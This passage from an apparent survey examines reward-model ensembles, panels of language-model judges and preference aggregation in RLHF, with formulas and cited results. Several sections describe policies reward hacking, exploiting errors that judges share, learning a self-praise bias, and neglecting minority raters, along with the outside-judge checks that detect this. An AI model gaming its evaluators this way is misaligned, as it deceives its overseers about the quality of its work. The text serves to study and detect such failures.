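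For example, suppose each reward model overrates a certain response by half a point on average, and the models' individual errors around that average are independent, with a standard deviation of one point. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 1.12 points for a single model, 0.67 for the average of five and 0.51 for the average of 100. Adding more models never brings it below 0.5. Overrating the response by half a point makes it 1.65 times as likely as an equally good one when $\beta = 1$, and 148 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$.

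As Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out, the theorem explains the herding in Eisenstein and colleagues' title. But it provides little information about small ensembles under a weak KL penalty. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, a constant in its proof could be as large as 7 when $\beta = 1$ and about five billion when $\beta = 0.1$. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy. In the Apple team's experiments, best-of-n selection came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short.

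The same mathematics applies when evaluators differ in taste, but $\bar r$ then represents the average of their preferences. If a fifth of the possible judges care strongly about citing sources and the rest are indifferent, $\bar r$ gives citations a fifth of the weight those judges would. Drawing more judges from the same population makes the reward a better estimate of this average but doesn't change the minority's weight in it.

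### Aggregation rules as attitudes to uncertainty

The conservative rules are a disadvantage if the members' low scores are mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum did worse overall than the other rules, while the mean was usually the best or close to it. More conservative rules did slightly better only for the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Coste and colleagues, who favored conservative rules, had used small reward models and labels they had deliberately corrupted. The two studies are consistent if conservative rules help mainly when the individual members are unreliable.

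Hahami and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. Under their soft minimum, described earlier, each rule amounts to an assumption about how uncertain the reward is. Using the mean amounts to assuming no uncertainty, using the minimum amounts to assuming that the lowest score from any member is correct, and using a variance penalty falls in between.

They also derive an optimistic version of the formula, in which uncertainty raises the reward. At $\tau = 1$, the optimistic version gives the response that exploits one member's error a reward of 3.41 and the cautious version gives it −0.28, compared with 0.6 for the mean and −0.5 for the minimum. The choice of rule alone thus determines whether the policy learns to produce such responses or avoid them.

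When the caution parameter $\tau$ is tied to $\beta$, as Hahami and colleagues propose, the choice of rule matters less under a heavy KL penalty because all the rules approach the mean. They recommend the minimum only when the reward model could be badly wrong. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of uncertainty. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of 71%, so the penalty on any one response depends partly on chance.

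More recently, Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained a reward model with eight internal components and then merged them into one by averaging their parameters. When the reward model's own training had used four or six of the specialized components at a time, policies trained against the merged model with PPO generally earned higher gold scores than policies trained against ensembles of four reward models combined by the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. The gold score still declined after its peak. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed errors that they all shared.

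### Panels of language-model judges

Many newer systems use general-purpose language models as judges instead of reward models fitted to human choices. When these judges come from different companies, their mistakes should vary more than those of five copies of one model, and their standards also differ.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions. One or two judges rated each response against a rubric. The table gives the results on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations.

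| Judges in training | How the ratings became a reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained model | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One rating | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | One rating | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One rating | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Mean, without disputed responses | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence-weighted mean | 0.330 |
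| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence-weighted mean, without disputed responses | 0.364 |

Using the plain mean of two judges gave a result between those from using each judge alone, so adding the weaker judge made the policy worse than using only the stronger one. The confidence-weighted mean gives more weight to a judge whose probabilities are concentrated on a single rating. Letting only the more confident judge decide each response produced a policy that scored 0.198, below the untrained model's 0.266, on a sample of 1,000 prompts with disputed responses removed.

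The largest gains came from dropping responses on which the two judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. The method replaces the reward of each such response with its group's average. This makes the response's training signal zero, so neither judge's rating of it has any influence.

This method can discard a justified low rating. In four runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, it dropped about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those cases. One dropped response contradicted an essential item in the rubric, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. If the two ratings had been averaged, DeepSeek's would have counted against the response. Because the response was dropped, training did nothing to discourage the error. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the filter could remove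 cases where only one judge detects a safety problem.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. For the Gemini and DeepSeek pair on the smaller sample, dropping 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping only 2% lowered it to 0.273. It is hard to see why a milder filter would do so much harm, so chance variation between training runs may explain part of the difference. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant across five runs.

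The study comes closer than the 2023 work to reporting how members of a panel rate the trained policy, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses. It gave 0.364 to the policy trained on both its own and DeepSeek's ratings, with disputed responses left out, and 0.339 to the policy trained on its ratings alone. Adding a second judge therefore did not lower GPT-4o-mini's score. GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another company, gave the same two policies 0.355 and 0.308. The gap between the two graders was larger for the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini alone, so that policy had adapted more closely to GPT-4o-mini's ratings. But the study doesn't report matching scores from DeepSeek, so it can't show whether training on both judges neglected one of them.

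Combining judges was less successful in *EvoLM* (2026), which compared several rules for combining five small judges, including averaging and majority voting. The resulting policies scored between 66.2% and 67.7%, while a policy trained with a single judge scored 69.3%. According to the paper, this is probably because the judges used their rating scales differently, so averaging distorted the ranking of the responses. Standardizing each judge's scores before combining them should reduce this problem. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this for five reward models.

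### Errors that several judges share

Judges from different developers can still be wrong together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve math problems using a combined reward from four language models, including itself. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

The form of that reward suggests that the evaluators shared an error. It was the average, across evaluators, of the log probability of answering "Yes" when asked to approve the solution, so a single strong rejection lowers it sharply. The reward is −1.23 if three evaluators approve with probability 0.9 and the fourth with 0.01, but −0.69 if all four approve with probability 0.5. A policy could therefore not easily keep raising this reward while one evaluator firmly rejected its solutions. Separate scores for the four evaluators would show whether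 they did share the error.

Results from training against a single judge suggest how much judges' errors overlap. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that most policies trained against judges without step-by-step reasoning eventually got the top score from those judges, while a stronger judge detected severe reward hacking. Training against both judges might have prevented this. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that policies trained against judges that do reason also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge. If both of those judges had been on a panel, both would have approved the responses.

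Judges that follow the same instructions also share any gaps in those instructions. The review describes training in which a strong judge did not become more likely to credit responses wrongly. But judges working without the rubric preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

Researchers can also use a panel of judges only to check responses and leave its verdicts out of the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge supplied the reward, and three stronger models from different companies later examined the same responses. A criterion counted as met only if all three agreed that it was. Because the policy never trained on the panel's verdicts, it could not learn weaknesses specific to the panel, but it could still exploit errors the panel shared with the training judge.

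### Training reinforces only the mistakes that the policy finds

Even a serious weakness in a judge has no effect on training until the policy produces a response that exploits it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how much this matters. Their original policy almost never produced the faulty responses they were studying, so for most runs they first fine-tuned it on data that contained some. Before reinforcement learning, they multiplied how often the fine-tuned policy produced each kind of faulty response by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The policy came to exploit a weakness in 12 of their 36 main runs. The weakness it exploited first had the highest product in all 12, but the highest rate of wrong acceptance in only six.

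Their experiments used one judge at a time, but the same reasoning applies to panels. Suppose one member of an ensemble wrongly rewards 30% of responses with a certain flaw, and another wrongly rewards 90% of responses with a different flaw. If the policy produces the first flaw in 2% of its responses and the second in 0.1%, a batch of 256 contains about 1.5 wrongly rewarded responses with the first flaw and 0.2 with the second. If the ensemble averages its members' scores and both errors add the same amount to the combined reward, training will probably exploit the more accurate member first. Which member most influences the policy can therefore depend on how often the policy already produces each flaw, as well as on the aggregation rule and the members' reliability.

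## Can disagreement among evaluators reveal exploitation or neglect?

Disagreement among evaluators is easy to measure, because it requires only their scores. It can be a sign that a policy is exploiting an evaluator's mistake or neglecting an evaluator, since it rises when evaluators make different mistakes or want different things. But a policy can exploit a mistake that all the evaluators share without causing any disagreement.

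### The two parts of an evaluator's error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can detect when developers average a panel's scores. They assume that each response has one true quality, $q$, and write judge $j$'s score as

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

Here $b_j$ is the judge's leniency on the prompt, which shifts the scores of all responses equally and doesn't affect their order. The error $e_j$ varies between responses and is the sum of the panel's mean error, $\bar e$, and the judge's deviation from it, $e_j - \bar e$. The mean error enters the combined reward, while the deviations make the judges disagree but cancel out of the reward.

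Suppose each of $J$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the mean error is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,\bigl[1 + (J-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Disagreement can be measured as the variance of the judges' scores for a response. If $J$ judges are equally lenient and their errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, disagreement averages $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$. This average and the error variance of the reward, which is the judges' mean score, add up to $\sigma^2$. For judges of a given accuracy, a higher correlation therefore means less disagreement and more error in the reward.

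The effective number of judges is the number with independent errors whose mean would be equally accurate:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges with an error correlation of 0.5 count as $10/5.5$, or about 1.8, independent judges. A hundred count as 1.98, and no panel with this correlation can count as more than two.

If $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance of the ten judges' mean error is 0.55 and their average disagreement is 0.45. For ten judges with uncorrelated errors, the figures are 0.10 and 0.90. The second panel disagrees twice as much, yet its mean score is far more accurate.

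### Why scores alone cannot expose a shared error

Suppose three judges give a response 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Its true quality may be 0.8, with errors that cancel out, or 0.3, with every judge adding half a point for a confident tone. The scores are the same either way, so nothing calculated from them can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, for any set of scores, part of the shared error can be reassigned to true quality without changing any score. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence or an additional assumption.

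Logical contradictions can sometimes provide that evidence. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked pairs of models about opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. Without labels, the check could show that the rate was at least 11%. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and it is hard to apply to a quality such as tact.

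### Searching more responses exposes more error

Suppose a policy produces $K$ responses and the panel picks the one with the highest mean score. For normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab show that the panel overrates its choice, on average and leaving leniency aside, by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\,\log K}$$

With the ten correlated judges, this limit is 1.95 for 32 responses and 2.76 for 1,024, so squaring the number of responses raises it by only about 41%. Adding judges barely helps, since a hundred judges with the same correlation would lower the limit for 32 responses only to 1.87.

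The actual error can be much smaller than the limit, and it never exceeded 56% of it in simulations of 120 settings. But the formula assumes that the distribution of the judges' errors stays the same throughout the search. Reinforcement learning can violate this assumption by moving the policy toward responses that the judges assess inaccurately, so the slow growth is not guaranteed during training.

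### Two independent measures of quality

Comparing the panel with an outside measure of quality, such as a stronger judge, can help find a shared error. But the judge makes mistakes too, and subtracting its score from every panel member's score adds the same mistake to all the estimated errors. This makes the panel's errors look more correlated than they are.

Afrin and Shihab address this with two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. For each response, they subtract each measure from the panel's mean score, remove the effect of leniency, and multiply the two differences. Averaging these products over many responses cancels the measures' own errors and leaves the variance of the panel's mean error. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single noisy measure gave an estimate of 1.626, while two equally noisy measures gave 0.623.

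The method has not yet produced a useful result on real data. Afrin and Shihab tried it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using the correct answers as one measure and a separate reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of responses, the limits on error were too loose to be informative in all 855 combinations of panel, aggregation rule and number of responses. They estimate that a precise result would take about 100,000 pairs. Open-ended prompts are harder because they have no answer key. When two reward models from different families, both candidates for the outside measure, ranked responses to such prompts, the correlation between their rankings was −0.21, compared with 0.42 on the math problems.

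### How independent are real judges?

Afrin and Shihab also compared panels of real reward models with a separate reward model. Four models from three families counted as only about 1.5 independent judges. The true number may be higher, because the comparison relied on one separate model, whose mistakes make the panel's errors look more correlated than they are.

Even correlated judges can be worth combining. In another of their tests, reward models chose among 32 answers to each math problem. The mean of five models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also overrated its choices less. No other aggregation rule was detectably better than the mean at picking correct answers. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

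The weak link between disagreement and error was known before language-model judges became common. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to compare summaries. Training on the examples where the members disagreed most worked no better than training on examples chosen at random. In a second experiment, a reference model supplied the labels, so the researchers could calculate each prediction's error. The correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, which means disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all started from one pretrained model. This fits the later finding that different pretraining makes ensembles more effective.

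Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how the meanings of two sentences were related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable minority readings.

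Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Voting can even do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

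Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method of reading the models' judgments, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two inaccurate models will often accept the same false claim even if their errors are unrelated, so a judge's accuracy matters as well as its family.

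### Neglect does produce disagreement

If training raises most evaluators' scores while one evaluator's score stagnates or falls, the scores move apart. Neglect is therefore visible in a way that shared error is not. But a single figure for disagreement doesn't identify the cause. Suppose five evaluators start by giving the policy's responses 0.5, and training ends in one of three ways:

| Outcome | Evaluators' scores | Mean | Disagreement |
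|---|---|---|---|
| All rate the responses higher | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The policy neglects one evaluator | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| The policy exploits one evaluator's error | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

The first outcome could be a real improvement or an exploited shared error. The second and third produce the same disagreement, and both raise the mean above its level before training. Only the separate scores show that one evaluator loses in the second and four lose in the third.

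Afrin and Shihab model every deviation from true quality as error, but a human rater's deviation may be a preference that the policy ought to respect. If it is, discarding disputed responses, as Liu, Harrington and colleagues did, would remove some of the evidence of neglect but keep errors that the evaluators share.

### Tracking each evaluator's score

Recording every evaluator's score throughout training is the most direct check for neglect, and researchers have tried it with separate rewards and criteria. Liu, Dong and colleagues used it to find that correctness began to fall again late in a GRPO run. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) gives a clearer example from training agents to edit video, with one reward for the process and another for the outcome. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after the 30th update.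 Over updates 41 to 50, the outcome reward averaged 0.257, compared with 0.394 in a run that gradually reduced the process reward's weight. This comparison is better evidence of learned neglect than the falling curve alone, because the outcome improved when the process reward's influence was changed.

Separate records can also show when exploitation starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to the reward, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and recorded the reward with and without it. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Outside such experiments, developers have no record of the reward without its biases.

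### Keeping some evaluators out of the reward

An evaluator that doesn't contribute to the reward can serve as a substitute. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and had two judges score its responses every 20 steps. The stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much to run, did not contribute to the reward. The scores it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores kept rising to 72%. A judge that was merely stricter would have given lower scores throughout, so strictness can't explain why the scores diverged.

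Comparing judges on individual criteria shows what the policy is learning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines medical criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With a weak training judge, the share of these that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The same study sorted criteria by type. The share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that required some content. It fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that checked for errors or unwanted content, which carried only 8.6% of the weight. This resembles neglect, but the researchers didn't test other weights, so low weight may not be the cause.

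Outside judges can miss a problem if they apply the same criteria as the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) excluded a set of physician-written criteria from training. The model's score on ordinary medical rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A judge from the same family as the training judge detected a smaller loss, so an outside judge should also be as unrelated to the training judge as possible.

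These checks can also confirm that training worked. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two outside judges, scoring without the rubric, rated models trained with it higher than models trained with a different reward. The gains were small, about 0.01 on a scale from zero to one.

### Results by rater group

The studies above track criteria and language-model judges, so it is only an inference that their method would extend to groups of human raters. Applying it to them would mean regularly asking people from each group to judge the current policy's responses, since older comparisons cover responses the policy may no longer produce. Experiments with simulated users do compare groups, but the researchers decide in advance which users the policy can manipulate.

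Average approval can hide a small group's losses. If a group makes up 5% of raters and approves 10 percentage points less often after training, while everyone else approves 2 points more often, overall approval still rises by 1.4 points. Measuring the group's approval to within 5 points takes about 400 independent judgments from its members. A random sample of raters would need about 8,000 judgments to include that many, so it is cheaper to recruit from the group directly.

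Developers who want to detect neglect should include some outside evaluators who share the standards of the raters with the least influence on the reward. An evaluator who shares the majority's standards may confirm that responses have improved and still miss that they have become worse for a minority.

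## When human raters disagree, whose preferences does the policy follow?

Disagreement between human raters can disappear from the reward before policy training begins, either when developers merge several labels into one or when they fit a single reward model to everyone's labels. To find out whether a policy neglects some raters, researchers therefore need to check how much of those raters' preferences remained at each stage.

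### What majority labels remove

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 online posts, each labeled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A majority label discards at least one of the three judgments on each of those posts, or at least 16% of all judgments in the training set.

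The losses are uneven. In the test set, crowdworkers disagreed on 68% of posts that the majority labeled "offensive" but on only 36% of those it labeled "normal". On 43% of disputed posts, they all agreed that the post was harmful and disagreed only about whether it was hate speech.

A classifier trained on the majority labels matched the majority on 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. Lower accuracy on disputed posts is unsurprising, since one changed vote would often have changed the label. The classifier's confidence is more worrying, because it still averaged 71% when the classifier was wrong about posts on the border between hate speech and offense. A 2–1 split and a unanimous vote produce the same majority label, so the training data didn't show which posts were contested.

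Earlier work suggests that dissent doesn't fall randomly among raters. If it did, each rater would lose a few votes and no one's views would disappear. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Prabhakaran and colleagues that majority voting can under-represent some sociodemographic groups. According to Muhumuza and colleagues, Fleisig and colleagues argued in 2023 that the majority may be wrong about statements aimed at a demographic group whose members are a minority of the raters. Predicting that group's ratings separately recovered information that the vote had removed.

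Davani and colleagues proposed a more general remedy in 2022, a model with a separate output for each rater, and found that it recovered minority perspectives. When Muhumuza and colleagues tried this with 106 crowdworkers, accuracy on disputed posts fell to 55%. But Muhumuza's team averaged the 106 outputs to get a prediction, which merges the raters again. HateXplain also has no demographic data on its crowdworkers, so it can't show whether the same groups are repeatedly overruled.

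Picking one winner can also hide agreement that several responses are acceptable. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on local topics. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority approved at least two responses, and choosing a single winner would discard all but one of them. The researchers give the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

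The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural perspectives than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between two responses cannot record.

### Noise, ambiguity and values

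Whether a discarded vote is a loss depends on why the rater dissented. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of about 10,000 comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed comparisons to identify the causes, and a dispute could have more than one.

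| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Among the causes of disagreement, rater errors are the closest to noise. If one rater misses a mistake that two others notice, a majority vote corrects the oversight. Other disagreements come from ambiguous prompts. When asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a server while another started acting as one. Raters who disagree about these responses might agree completely if the prompt were clearer. Disputes about length are mostly about taste, and disputes about safety can involve differences in values. A vote settles these disputes in favor of one side without correcting any mistake.

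Asking the same person twice can reveal noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched existing datasets for cases where this had happened by chance. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and zero. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

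Removing inconsistent raters to reduce disagreement changes the standard the panel applies. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters in a dataset of harm ratings at the median level of inconsistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. In simulated panels of five that decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful, using only consistent raters instead of drawing from all raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only inconsistent raters changed it on 11.

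That comparison measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on one theme, relative to the rater's scores in general. A careful rater who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones on the same theme would also look inconsistent. Filtering out inconsistent raters could therefore remove the more permissive raters' values along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

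The HateXplain dataset allows another check because its crowdworkers highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts at the border between hate speech and offense, Muhumuza and colleagues measured how much two people's highlights overlapped, on a scale from zero to one. The overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Many dissenters apparently noticed the same words but drew the line between hate speech and offense in a different place, though with only three labels per post, we can't rule out some carelessness.

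### A pooled reward model can overrule the majority

Developers can skip the vote and fit the reward model to every label. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry fitting then ranks responses by Borda count, which can differ from majority rule.

The reason lies in the condition for the best fit. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of raters who prefer response $a$ to response $b$. If every pair appears equally often and the scores are unrestricted, the best scores satisfy, for each response $a$,

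$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p_{ab}$$

The left side adds up the model's predicted chances that $a$ beats each alternative, and the right side adds up the actual shares. A response with a larger total on the right must get a higher score, whichever alternatives it beat.

Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second.

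| Response | Points from the three raters | Points from the two raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Three of five raters prefer A to both B and C. B still wins the Borda count, because everyone ranks it first or second while the other two raters rank A last. The fitted model scores B 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C, so it predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of the raters prefer B. A policy trained on these scores would favor B over A, following the two-rater minority.

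Pooling can thus favor a minority whose first choice is widely acceptable. The result also depends on which options the developers compare and how often. If they leave out C, A wins by three votes to two. If they keep C but show raters the pair A and B more than twice as often as either other pair, A also wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also exploit the rule. If A's three supporters falsely ranked C above B, A would win with six points to C's five and B's four.

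More comparison data would not solve the problem of preferences that differ in strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by their average benefit to raters, because different sets of benefits can produce the same comparisons.

They also tested pooling on a real dataset in which raters judged helpfulness in half the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. They gave the fitted models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model fitted only to the helpfulness data rated the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 4%, and the pooled model in 25%. On ordinary prompts, the helpfulness model predicted which response raters found more helpful with 73% accuracy, and the pooled model with 68%. Despite the even split in the data, the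 pooled model stayed much closer to the helpfulness model on ordinary prompts than to the harmlessness model on jailbreaks.

### A fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give any response any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, and this restriction can produce a ranking that no rater supports. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features.

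Suppose developers collect comparisons of responses P, Q and R from all raters and fit a linear reward with two features, detail and warmth, measured relative to an ordinary response. Two thirds of raters like both features equally. The other third dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the larger group | Value to the smaller group | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
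| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

In every comparison of P, Q and R, two thirds of the raters choose the more detailed response. The best fit therefore spaces the three scores evenly, which it can do with a weight of 0.47 on detail and none on warmth. Response S is slightly warmer and slightly less detailed than R. Both groups prefer S to R, but the fitted reward ranks S below R.

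Economists say a rule violates Pareto optimality when it ranks an option below one that everyone likes less. In this example, the developers could have added comparisons with S to the data. But Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can fail even when the data contain every rater's complete ranking, including the unanimous preference.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains that raters' disagreements keep the fitted weights from growing without limit, so the weights are a compromise between comparisons. Frequent comparisons, and those between very different responses, affect the fit most. Ranking two nearly identical responses in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss, even if all raters agree on the right order.

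Hollender and Kraiczy also show that more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer, can fail in the same way. For linear rewards, they prove that the failure disappears under idealized conditions, where comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. There is no reason to expect ordinary preference data to meet those conditions.

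No one knows how often large reward models make this mistake. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports fewer violations with another fitting method than with a linear Bradley–Terry model, but modern reward models also learn their features and are far more flexible than either. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous. The result matters more when the evaluators are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one response is better by all of them.

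### Confident scores for divided raters

Reward models also tend to favor one response when raters are split. Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on each of their two datasets and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons from each. The gap between two responses' scores was similar whether raters agreed or disagreed, although ideally a model would give nearly equal scores to responses that divide raters.

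One model learned from raters' combined scores to predict scores for responses on a five-point scale. When raters comparing two responses agreed on a winner, the model's scores for the two differed by an average of 1.57 points. The average difference was 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most raters called the comparison a tie.

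Training on every rater's label instead of the combined label made the models less decisive overall, but no better at distinguishing divisive comparisons from the rest. This is probably because each comparison has only a handful of labels, so the model relies on patterns from the rest of the data. If longer responses usually win, it will confidently predict that the longer response wins even where raters are evenly split about length. In a particular dispute, the model may therefore follow the preferences of people who judged other prompts.

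### What happens to small groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues derive a lower bound on how badly a pooled reward fits one group. If $\phi^*$ denotes the parameters of the pooled reward and $\phi_u^*$ those of a reward fitted to group $u$ alone, then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \geq \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the features. The factor $1 - \eta_u$ comes from averaging. Suppose 80% of the feedback comes from a group that chooses a certain response 90% of the time, and the rest comes from a group that chooses it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 74%, which is 16 points below the larger group's rate and 64 points above the smaller group's.

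A group's exact size matters less once it is small. Reducing its share of the feedback from 20% to 5% raises $1 - \eta_u$ only from 0.80 to 0.95. A second bound, on the reward the group loses after policy training, grows as the KL penalty weakens.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect with two groups of raters, which GPT-4 simulated under different instructions. When the groups were equal in size, a pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group outnumbered the second two to one, accuracy for the second group was 49%, and at ten to one it was 42%. Accuracy for the first group stayed between 72% and 73% at all the unequal ratios. Most of the drop in accuracy for the second group had appeared by two to one, as one would expect if the larger group decides which response scores higher wherever the two conflict.

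A reward model trained on pooled ratings can fit one group better than others even when the groups are the same size. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model had 56% accuracy for the group it fitted best and about 40% for each of the others. Separate reward models for each group reached 64% to 73%. The paper calls the best-fitted group a majority, but all three groups had the same number of raters. The pooled model was right only 47% of the time overall, worse than guessing, so it poorly represents reward models in use.

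Neither of these results involves a policy. By the time policy training starts, the reward may already be wrong about a group's preferences more often than it is right.

### The policy that learned sentiment but not concision

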